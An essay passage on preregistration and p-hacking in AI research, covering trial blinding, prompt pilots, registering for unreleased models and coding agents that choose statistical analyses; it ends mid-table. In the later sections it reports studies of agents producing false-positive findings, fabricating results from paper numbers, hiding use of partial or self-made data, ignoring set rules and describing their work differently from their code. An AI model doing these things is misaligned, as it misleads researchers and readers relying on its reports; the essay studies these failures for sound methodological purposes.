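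An independent statistician assigned participants separately for the morning and afternoon sessions so that each group would fit into its laboratory space. The assignment program took its random numbers from the NIST beacon at times the team had preregistered on AsPredicted. This put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. The statistician uploaded the table directly to a research database that hid the assignments, and the study staff had no access to it.

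The beacon alone would not have kept the table secret, because anyone with the registered times, the program and the participant list could probably have recomputed it. But the statistician assigned all 153 people in one batch, so nobody could choose whom to enrol based on a coming assignment, and hiding the table was mainly useful for blinding.

Participants knew which group they were in but submitted samples under coded identities. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and took no part in assessing or analysing them. The team mixed samples from both groups before testing, so that the assessors couldn't infer a sample's group from when it arrived.

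Blinding also made later changes to the plan less worrying. The team registered the trial before participants began, and registered a detailed analysis plan after the study had started but before anyone unblinded the data. Between the two registrations, they replaced the planned z-test with Fisher's exact test because so few people had succeeded, and Fisher's test suits small counts better. After the study ended, they also lowered the pass mark for the virus-production task fivefold. They could see that success was rare overall, but as long as the blinding held, they could not tell which group a change would favour.

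The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, and the trial found no significant benefit from AI (p = 0.759). This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, because success rates were far lower than the roughly 40% and 19% Hong and colleagues had planned for. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

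The main analysis in the registered plan included everyone who had been assigned to a group and combined the three tasks. In a secondary analysis of the cell culture task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Without a plan, the team could have presented the analysis of regular attenders as the main one and reported that AI significantly helps novices grow cells.

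The team also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a reduction in success and a large increase. Hong and colleagues label this analysis post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data. It is a reasonable basis for planning a larger trial but doesn't overturn the main result.

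### Guidelines for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials like this one. It advises researchers to measure participants' expertise and familiarity with AI first, then randomise within groups of similar people. It also advises them to randomise in blocks if the trial has fewer than 500 participants. Hong and colleagues grouped people only by session, but the two arms were still well balanced. Researchers who use blocks in a trial that enrols people one at a time should vary the block size so that staff can't guess the next assignment.

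Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the software, the random seed, when the assignment took place, who carried it out and how they concealed it. This information helps readers judge concealment, but reporting a seed doesn't rule out seed shopping. To rule that out, researchers would need to name a beacon pulse in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, or have someone independent draw the table.

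Even a well-drawn table can't keep the conditions distinct once a trial is under way. Two risks described in the guidelines, control participants using AI on their own and models changing during the study, both occurred in Hong and colleagues' trial. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions. The AI group gained access to two new models in August, including GPT-5, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

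Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are more reliable. The guidelines are also hard for small teams to follow. For example, the recommended threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI requires more participants than the usual threshold of 0.05, and Hong and colleagues had too few even for the usual threshold.

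## Trial runs before registration, and registering for a model not yet released

Hong and colleagues could hardly have run their trial in secret first, because it took eight weeks and 153 people. An experiment on a chatbot can take minutes, so a researcher can run it privately, find a configuration that works, register that configuration and run it again. Registration relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can query a released model at any time, so the researcher may already know roughly what the official data will look like.

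### Running first and registering afterwards

Suppose the researcher uses the paired design for the politeness experiment, asking all 400 questions both ways at a temperature of zero. On Monday she compares 15 polite wordings with the blunt one. If politeness makes no difference in general, each wording still has about a 5% chance of a significant result on these particular questions, so there is up to a 54% chance that at least one will seem to work. She registers that wording on Tuesday and runs the official experiment on the same 400 questions on Wednesday. It will probably succeed because the chatbot gives mostly the same answers as on Monday.

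Nothing in the record looks wrong. The plan is precise, its genuine timestamp predates every official response, and a paired design has no allocation table to rig.

The harm from trial runs depends on what changes before the official run. If she used 400 new questions on Wednesday, the winning wording would have only a 5% chance of succeeding again, however many wordings she had tried. But she could secretly run trials on the new questions too.

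### Is registration pointless when a run costs a dollar?

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argued that registration was unlikely to work for AI experiments. In his view, a registry works for ordinary experiments because each one has a fixed cost, so anyone who secretly ran a study of people before registering it would have to recruit and pay participants twice. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". The experiments in his paper cost about $50 in total. He preferred a norm of publishing code that anyone can copy and rerun, so that sceptics can check whether small changes in wording alter the result.

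In a February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning drop the remark about registration and warn that researchers can try many prompts and report only the favourable results. As safeguards, they recommend making the code public and showing that the result holds for many versions of the prompt. In one of their experiments, a model judges whether it is unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated it in ten languages, and had GPT-4 write ten alternative scenarios and ten more intended to produce different answers.

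Testing many versions is good practice, but Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers also choose which robustness checks to run and report. A wrong conclusion can easily pass such a check. When Baumann and colleagues considered only the best models, at least one configuration gave a wrong conclusion for 66.5% of hypotheses, averaged over the types of error. Requiring at least two of those models to agree on the wrong conclusion lowered the figure only to 58.4%.

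Vaccaro replies to Horton that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can search through configurations for almost no money without readers knowing. Vaccaro compares AI experiments with systematic reviews. Reanalysing published studies also costs very little, yet researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a register for planned reviews, because reviewers have so much freedom over which studies and outcomes to include.

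Vaccaro is right that cheap experiments need some constraint, but this doesn't show that registration can provide it. Horton's point about incentives still stands, since a second run costs someone who wants to cheat almost nothing. PROSPERO, the registry for systematic reviews, has the same gap, because reviewers can read the trials before registering the review. Registration still helps honest researchers. If their official run fails, they can't talk themselves into trying one more prompt without departing from their plan, and that kind of drift is probably more common than deliberate fraud.

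### Declaring the trial runs

Vaccaro's main remedy is to make researchers declare their pilot history when they register, stating how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Readers need to know about the earlier prompts because the researcher may have chosen the registered one for the results it gave. Vaccaro doesn't regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct, since developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment.

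A useful declaration would state which questions the pilots used and whether any of them reappear in the official run, as well as how many prompts were tested. Readers can't judge the harm from the number of prompts alone, because three tested on the official questions could decide the result even though fifteen tested on throwaway questions do little harm.

Like the template's attestation, this declaration depends on the researcher's honesty. Vaccaro expects lies to be easier to detect if researchers also share their raw outputs and code, but that seems optimistic for lies about pilots. The outputs of the official run look the same whether or not the researcher ran a pilot first, and the code doesn't record how often she ran earlier versions. A provider's billing records might reveal the extra requests, but she could have used another account.

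### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a way around this problem that doesn't depend on what the researcher says about her pilots. She runs the official test on a model that nobody outside the company developing it can have used when she registers. Their protocol works like this:

1. The researcher develops her experiment on current models, trying as many configurations as she likes.
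2. She settles on one procedure, including the prompt, sampling parameters, parsing rules and analysis.
3. She writes a rule that determines which future models are eligible, and what happens if two come out together or one gives unusable answers.
4. She registers the procedure and the rule.
5. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the registered procedure on it and reports the result.

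Thomas and colleagues limited their own test to general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They excluded small and specialised versions. If several eligible models came out at the same time, the researchers would take the one that OpenRouter listed first. They would rerun each invalid answer once and drop it if it was still invalid, and they would drop a model if more than half its answers were invalid.

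The protocol is weaker for anyone with early access to a model, such as the developer's employees and outside testers. It also doesn't by itself stop a researcher from running the registered procedure several times on the new model and reporting the best run, though she could gain only from random variation in the responses.

Waiting for a new model would not be enough without registration, because the researcher could search for a favourable configuration as soon as the model was released. Four of the six eligible models released after Thomas and colleagues registered their study gave a false result with at least one configuration.

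### Two tasks with nothing to find

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a human or by AI. The reviews came from a 2020 machine-learning conference, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair kept by a diet-app user on consecutive days, and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in half of the pairs, so there was no overall drop for a researcher to find.

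They gave both tasks to 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, using 11 configurations. One used a plain prompt, and five added something to it, such as labelled examples, detailed criteria or a hint that people often switch to healthier food on the second day. Two kept the plain prompt but changed the sampling parameters, and three presented the items in batches of ten.

They counted a hack whenever the share of the answer that the researcher wanted reached a fixed bar. Write H(m, c) = 1 if configuration c hacks model m and 0 if it doesn't, and let m′ be the next eligible model that gives usable answers with that configuration. The mitigation rate is then the share of hacks that fail on the next model:

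mitigation rate = (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 and H(m′, c) = 0) ÷ (number of pairs with H(m, c) = 1 for which m′ exists)

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the researcher wants | "AI" | "Day 2" |
| True share | 0% | 50% |
| Share that counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
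| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

The intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the hacks as independent, but all 44 in the diet task involve the same 100 pairs of diaries, and many involve the same models.

Most of this analysis reconstructs what would have happened if someone had registered each hack when it first worked, but Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. The first eligible model after they registered was Grok 4.20, released on 31 March 2026. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok. With only seven cases, a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. GPT 5.4 had come out too late to be on their registered list of pilot models, but the result is similar for the previous model, GPT 5.3, since all five configurations that had hacked it also failed on Grok.

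### How much of the protection is chance

The threshold in the diet task is very low. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. A configuration that hacked one such model would therefore fail on the next about 69% of the time by chance, even if the two models were identical. The measured rate was 72.7%, and its confidence interval includes 69%. The diet task therefore gives no good evidence that changing the model blocks more hacks than an independent repeat on the old model would.

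The models weren't simply guessing, but their own results also suggest that most of the hacks were luck. In the diet task, 44 of the 184 combinations of model and configuration with usable answers (24%) reached the bar. Among configurations that had just hacked one model, 27% also hacked the next, so a hack on one model barely helped predict the result on the next.

In the peer reviews, by contrast, 26% of hacks recurred on the next model, although only 12% of all usable combinations were hacks. Some configurations apparently pushed successive models in the same direction, and using a new model protects less well against that.

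A conventional significance threshold would have left almost nothing to study in the diet task. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 of 100 answers to be "Day 2", and only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%. With that threshold, a hack that passed by chance would fail an independent repeat about 95% of the time. The 73% figure therefore depends heavily on the threshold Thomas and colleagues chose, and other researchers shouldn't treat it as the protocol's general success rate.

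This doesn't undermine the reasoning behind the protocol, which takes away the researcher's freedom to search. In the diet task, someone free to try all 11 configurations could have found a hack on 15 of the 18 models with usable answers, or 83%. Someone who had committed to a configuration that worked on the previous model would have succeeded 27% of the time. The researcher might have got much of the same protection by running one registered configuration on new diaries with the old model. With an unreleased model, though, outsiders can be fairly sure she hadn't already tried it.

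A better test would rerun every hack on the same model with fresh diaries and compare the failure rate with the rate on the next model. The mitigation analysis doesn't make this comparison, which would matter most for configurations that bias several models in the same way. Of the 12 diet hacks that recurred, 10 came from two configurations, the prompt with labelled examples and the setting that made responses less random. With the labelled examples, five of eight hacks carried over. This pattern emerged only from looking through all 11 configurations, so it needs testing on new data.

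### Beating the protocol, and finding real effects

Thomas and colleagues simulated two ways a researcher might try to beat the protocol by choosing her configuration more carefully. She could register the configuration with the highest share of wanted answers on the latest model, or the one that has hacked the most models so far. At least 60% of the hacks still failed in every setting. They also considered a researcher who makes only one company's models eligible, hoping that its next model will behave like the last. At least half the hacks failed for each company, but some of these rates are based on very few cases.

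A researcher could also get around the protocol by registering many configurations in private and revealing only whichever one works on the new model, which is called selective opening. Registries can make this harder. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes, for example, checks in which software flags registrations that are too similar, and similar registrations filed within days of each other link to one another.

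To check whether the safeguard also hid real effects, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They measured how often an effect detected with one model was also detected with the next. As a baseline, they repeated the test on the same model with a new sample of diaries. The two detection rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals at every effect size.

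That is encouraging, but a threshold of 53 out of 100 is easy to reach. If the second day were lower in 60% of pairs, a model that labelled every pair correctly would reach 53 about 94% of the time, but would reach 59, the count required by the usual 5% threshold, only about 62% of the time. Researchers using the 5% threshold would therefore need more diaries to detect an effect of that size reliably.

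The delay is usually short. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. The longest gap, over the winter, was 49 days. A narrower rule can mean a longer wait. A researcher interested only in Google's models could have waited up to 89 days, between releases in February and May 2026. Thomas and colleagues also suggest building the protocol into software for AI agents that do research on their own.

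### Claims about one named model

The protocol suits experiments that use the model as a measuring instrument. Any difference in calories is in the diaries, so a competent new model should detect it too. When the experiment studies the model itself, the effect may exist only in that model. A researcher who wants to know whether GPT-6.1 Sol answers polite questions more accurately can't find out by testing the next model released, especially if another company makes it.

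Failure on the next model is also ambiguous in such cases, because the effect may never have existed, or it may have been real in the old model and absent from the new one. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) show that the second possibility is common over longer periods. They repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. By their measure, 44% of the findings had expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

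In one 2023 study, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invented references when given the same prompts, but this doesn't mean the 2023 result was a false positive.

Ten days is much shorter than the periods that Queen and Zou studied, so fewer effects should disappear between registration and the next release. But a single release can bring a large change, or come from a company whose models behave differently. A researcher could register one run on the named model and another on the next eligible model. The first run would test the original claim, though she could have tried it before registering. The second would show whether the effect extends to a model she couldn't have tried.

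### Using new questions instead

A researcher who has to study one released model can use new questions in place of a new model. Developers of predictive models do something similar when they hold back a test set, as Hofman and colleagues recommend. Vaccaro objects that behavioural experiments on AI often have no test set to hold back, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. That is true of an experiment built around a single economic game with fixed wording, but many experiments use questions or scenarios that a researcher could replace. For instance, one of Horton and colleagues' alternatives to the scenario about snow shovel prices after a storm has a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday.

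The new questions help only if the researcher can't try them beforehand. A colleague outside the team could write them and withhold them until she has registered her plan. She could also let a randomness beacon choose them from a public pool, but if the pool holds a few thousand short questions, she could test them all in advance for very little money. For a labelling task, the simplest solution may be to use texts that don't exist yet, such as newspaper articles published in the month after registration.

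Using new questions removes the advantage of a set that gave a favorable result by chance, but not the errors a model makes consistently. For example, the mistakes behind GPT-4o's false positives in the study by Baumann and colleagues would probably recur on new texts of the same kind. A different model may make different mistakes, so changing both the texts and the model is a stronger test than changing either alone.

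### Having someone else repeat the experiment

Independent replication doesn't depend on the first researcher's honesty about her trial runs, and the low cost that worried Horton makes it much easier. But the replicator has to do more than rerun the published configuration, because it may be the one that happened to work. If she chooses her own questions and wording, she can find out whether politeness helps in general or one polite sentence worked on the original 400 questions.

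A replicator also can't expect exactly the same numbers, since a hosted model's responses can vary even at a temperature of zero. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, recommends treating each response as a draw from a distribution. She should therefore repeat the experiment often enough to estimate the variation before concluding that the original result failed to replicate.

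A claim about one model also can't be replicated once the company withdraws the model. Horton foresaw this in 2023 and suggested repeating his experiments on newer models, since psychologists can't count on having the same volunteers again either. By the paper's 2026 revision, OpenAI had retired the GPT-3 models he had used. Horton and colleagues moved the old results to an appendix and ran the experiments on newer models. The new results can show whether the findings hold more widely, but they can't verify what GPT-3 did.

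## When an AI agent chooses the analysis

A researcher can collect new data and still report a misleading p-value if she lets an AI agent choose the test. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are language models that can read files and write and run programs. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code data on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent had run every pairwise correlation and group comparison and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). The agent mentioned its search, but anyone who saw only the p-value would assume it came from a single test.

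### Selection without p-hacking

Suppose the researcher in the politeness experiment gives an agent all the marked answers and asks whether politeness helps. The agent sees a gap in arithmetic but none in history, so it runs a significance test on the arithmetic answers. The researcher never asked for a significant result and saw only one p-value, so she may report it in good faith. This is Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, except that the researcher may not know which analyses the agent considered.

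*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, November 2026) measured how often AI agents report false positives when they choose the analysis. It used 100 simulated trials of a job-support programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. When asked for one "compelling, defensible finding", Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol 88% and GPT-6 Luna 98%.

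When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data with no effects, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, so the tests themselves were sound. The excess significant results came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data. The prompt asked for something compelling, so the rates on the original data probably overstate how often an agent would mislead someone who asked a neutral question.

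### What a plan for an agent has to fix

A researcher who writes only "an agent will test whether politeness helps" in the plan leaves the important choices open. To make the plan binding, the researcher has to fix the agent's prompt, its underlying model and the analyses it may run.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show why naming the question isn't enough. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They prompted some agents with a pro-immigration view and others with an anti-immigration one. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and picked one to report. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the exact quantity to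 estimate in advance, because the agents could still choose other parts of the analysis, such as what to adjust for.

The results also depend on the model. Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results with Sonnet 4.6, but with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, none of the agents with an assigned view reported a significant result that matched it. A model can also behave well on one task and badly on another. When asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" in a classic dataset on minimum wages, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values because that "would overstate the evidence", but it produced false positives in 74% of the simulated trials.

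The plan also needs a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which the agent declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. The agent mostly dropped its decision rule instead of loosening it.

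Asher and colleagues address this question directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). Miao and colleagues report that, in this line of research, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but ordinary prompts and prompts that merely favoured one answer had only modest effects. This seems more reassuring than the simulated trials, where agents could choose among many outcomes and had to deliver a compelling finding, but an agent may resist pressure towards a particular answer and still pick whichever result looks strongest.

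When an AI agent makes up results, it can be hard to tell which part of its instructions is responsible. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce the results. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because material was missing. Without the original paper, Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten. With the paper and a prompt to choose analyses that matched it, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%, and otherwise they made up results using numbers from the paper. With the paper but no such prompt, Claude Code scored 63% and Codex 90%, so only the Codex results are evidence that the prompt itself did harm.

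### Deriving a correction

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct the p-value afterwards. Call the agent's chosen analysis q and its p-value p, and suppose that q's null hypothesis is true. If someone had fixed q in advance, p would be no larger than some value u with probability u. What matters now is the same probability among the datasets on which the agent picks q. Bayes' rule gives

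Pr(p ≤ u | agent picks q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent picks q | p ≤ u) ÷ Pr(agent picks q) = u × λ(u)

Here λ(u), the selection multiplier, is the chance that the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is u or lower, divided by the overall chance that it picks it. Setting u to the reported p-value gives the corrected one:

corrected p = reported p × λ

A multiplier λ of 2.42 turns a reported p-value of 0.02 into a corrected p-value of 0.048. If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. If the agent picks the analysis only when the result is at least as strong as the reported one, λ is 1/p and the corrected p-value is 1.

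Even a mild preference for smaller p-values raises the false-positive rate. Suppose an agent picks q with probability 1 − p. Its overall chance of picking q is then one half, and λ(u) is 2 − u. At the 5% threshold, the false-positive rate is therefore 0.05 × 1.95, or 9.75%.

### Replaying the agent

Nobody can read the multiplier off a single run, but unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The method works like this:

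1. Draw many random subsamples of the original data, without repeating any unit.
2. Run the agent's original analysis code on each, and separate the subsamples where the p-value is at or below the reported one from the rest.
3. Reset the agent and give it the original prompt with one subsample. Repeat this for many subsamples from both groups.
4. Have each replayed agent state its model and null hypothesis, then ask whether they match the original.
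5. Calculate a₁, the share of matches in the favourable group, and a₀, the share in the other group. The multiplier is a₁ ÷ (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues wrote to Luna posing as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna tried six outcomes and chose support for government help for the unemployed, which was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). In the replays, it picked the same analysis for 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. This gives a multiplier of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.0299, which is still significant.

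The table gives the share of datasets with a significant result before and after the correction. After the correction, a result counts as significant only if the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05.

| Data given to Luna | Luna's own p-value | After replay | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Data from three real studies, with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
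| Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction brings the false positive rate close to 5%, but it misses more real effects than a registered test whose author already knew which outcome to examine. It is simpler to let the agent explore half the data and test its chosen analysis on the other half. By a standard power calculation, testing employment on that second half would detect the two effects about 52% and 85% of the time. These rates are close to those of the replay method, and no replays are needed. But with only half the data to explore, the agent might choose the wrong outcome more often. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that splitting the data restricts the agent.

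### Assumptions and cost

The method assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data. If the researcher dislikes the first answer and rewords her request, replaying the agent doesn't reproduce her part in the search. The method also requires that the analysis would have a valid p-value if chosen in advance, that the data consist of independent units, and that the agent accurately report what it did. Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check Luna's matches on the minimum-wage data.

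The hardest assumption to check is that the agent selects at least as strongly on the subsamples as on the full data. A pattern that affects its choice in data on 2,000 people may not show up in data on 200, and running more replays can't fix that. The agent must also choose the original analysis again in enough replays for the method to give an estimate. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, it never did, so Gunsilius and colleagues had no estimate and treated the result as not significant.

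Most of the cost comes from the replays. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. A run in Miao and colleagues' study took 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, the 1,000 replays for the think-tank result would cost $1,680, and the 3,000 that Gunsilius and colleagues used for the minimum-wage data would cost about $5,000. The replays can run in parallel, but a fixed plan needs only one run.

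### Why the agent's own correction falls short

Agents that have run many tests often apply a standard correction themselves. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the replay method gave 0.053.

A correction for multiple tests works if the researcher fixes the list of tests in advance and includes every analysis she might report. Sol counted only the 26 tests it ran on this dataset. When it was replayed on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. The list therefore left out analyses Sol might have chosen with other data, but correcting for those 26 tests was already enough to make the finding non-significant.

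Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials with no effects, Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in their reports, but Luna corrected only 58%. None of the agents returned a corrected p-value as its main result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave one in the opening.

### Agents that run whole studies

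Some agents also design the experiment and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which machine-learning experiment to report. They took five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores without changing their training or validation scores. Both systems still tended to favour candidates with high test scores, even when their training and validation scores were poor. A test score chosen this way overstates performance, much as a p-value picked from several tests overstates the evidence.

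Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures of success. But both systems sometimes ran experiments on part of the data, or on data they had generated themselves, without disclosing it in the paper.

Agents can also give up on attractive claims too easily. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days, $3,000 for model use and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both attempts.

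Two case studies can't show how common this is, although a rerun of one with another model had nearly all the same problems. Both attempts used models older than those in Gunsilius and colleagues' study. A registered plan could guard against premature negative claims by setting a minimum sample size and specifying what result would count against the hypothesis. But the agents might not follow it, since they ignored explicit rules on how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

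### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent can write a detailed plan in minutes, hash it and get a timestamp before running the official analysis. This prevents selection only if the agent hasn't already seen the data. In the minimum-wage experiment, Luna inspected the data in the first tenth of its work in 94% of replays, and ran an analysis before saving any script in 98%. A plan locked after these steps would have a genuine timestamp but could still depend on the results.

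A safer arrangement is to give the agent a description of the variables and some made-up data in the same format. The agent writes the plan and code, the researcher locks both, and an ordinary program runs the code once on the real data. Even this may fail for well-known datasets, because the agent may remember published results. Sonnet 5.5 named the original minimum-wage study in 18.7% of its logs.

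Using an ordinary program for the last step also keeps the agent from adding to its plan. In a study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, each agent wrote a research design before its analysis. The researchers measured the number of planned models by counting the combinations of outcomes and immigration measures in each design. Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many models as planned, and human teams ran 1.8 times as many. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs ranged from 2 models to 58. Some of the extra models may have been reasonable robustness checks, which do no harm if the planned result remains the main one.

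Agents also make selective opening easier, since an agent can write a hundred different plans in an afternoon.

### Logs as a record of the search

Software can save every command an AI agent runs and every result it gets, while human analysts seldom record every model they try. Miao and colleagues used such logs to trace how the beliefs they assigned to agents shaped the results. In the first of ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical estimates. Their estimates diverged as they explored, and the gap widened again when they chose which model to report.

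Reviewers could hardly have spotted this from the final analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 summaries, and panels of human experts approved, by majority, 78% of a sample of 40. Luo and colleagues tested whether logs and code help an AI auditor judge if a study has a methodological flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

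Logs are too long for most readers, so researchers are building tools to summarise them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) charts the choices an agent makes among possible analyses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) extracts these decisions from agents' code and written explanations, and reports measurable differences between the code and the explanations. An auditor should therefore check the code instead of relying on the agent's account.

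Even a complete log records only what the agent did with one dataset, but the multiplier depends on what the agent would have done with others. In the think-tank example, Luna described its tests of further outcomes in the log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate", and the replays confirmed that its choice depended on the results. Some of the search may also be missing from the log, because OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' internal reasoning. As with hashed transcripts, a published log doesn't reveal whole runs that the researcher left out.

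Miao and colleagues use logged analyses from many runs to calculate an m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the think-tank result, so the result was unremarkable among 811 logged analyses. A typical result can still come from selection, because an unusual dataset can push many analyses in the same direction. The m-value also depends on which prompts produced the comparison analyses.

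## Whether registration changes what gets published

If registration stops researchers from choosing outcomes and analyses after they see the results, fields that adopt it should publish fewer positive results (those that support the hypothesis). Medicine, psychology and economics have used registration long enough to check this. But researchers registered because a rule required it or because they preferred to, not because they were randomly assigned to, so registered studies may differ from unregistered ones in other ways.

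### Heart trials before and after 2000

The sharpest drop in positive results appears in large American heart trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the one meant to decide whether the treatment works. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

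Outcome switching could account for a drop of this size. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their authors had been free to present that measure as the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact figure depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are among the twelve. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome. The earlier authors therefore had more freedom to switch outcomes, but this doesn't prove that they did.

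Many other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a move to tougher comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They had more trouble ruling out the effect of improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause.

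The dates raise a further doubt. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before that year. Their researchers registered after starting the trials but before publishing. Registration could still have discouraged them from changing the primary outcome when they wrote the paper, but it can't have fixed their choices from the beginning.

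### Registered and unregistered studies in psychology

Psychologists have mostly compared registered and unregistered studies from similar periods, so changes over time are less likely to distort the comparison. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, and Toth and colleagues combined registered reports with other pre-registered studies.

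In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched each of 193 pre-registered studies with an unregistered one that came from the same year and cited much of the same literature. They excluded registered reports. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies linking brain measurements to psychological traits. Only 26 of them mentioned a registration.

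| Study | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
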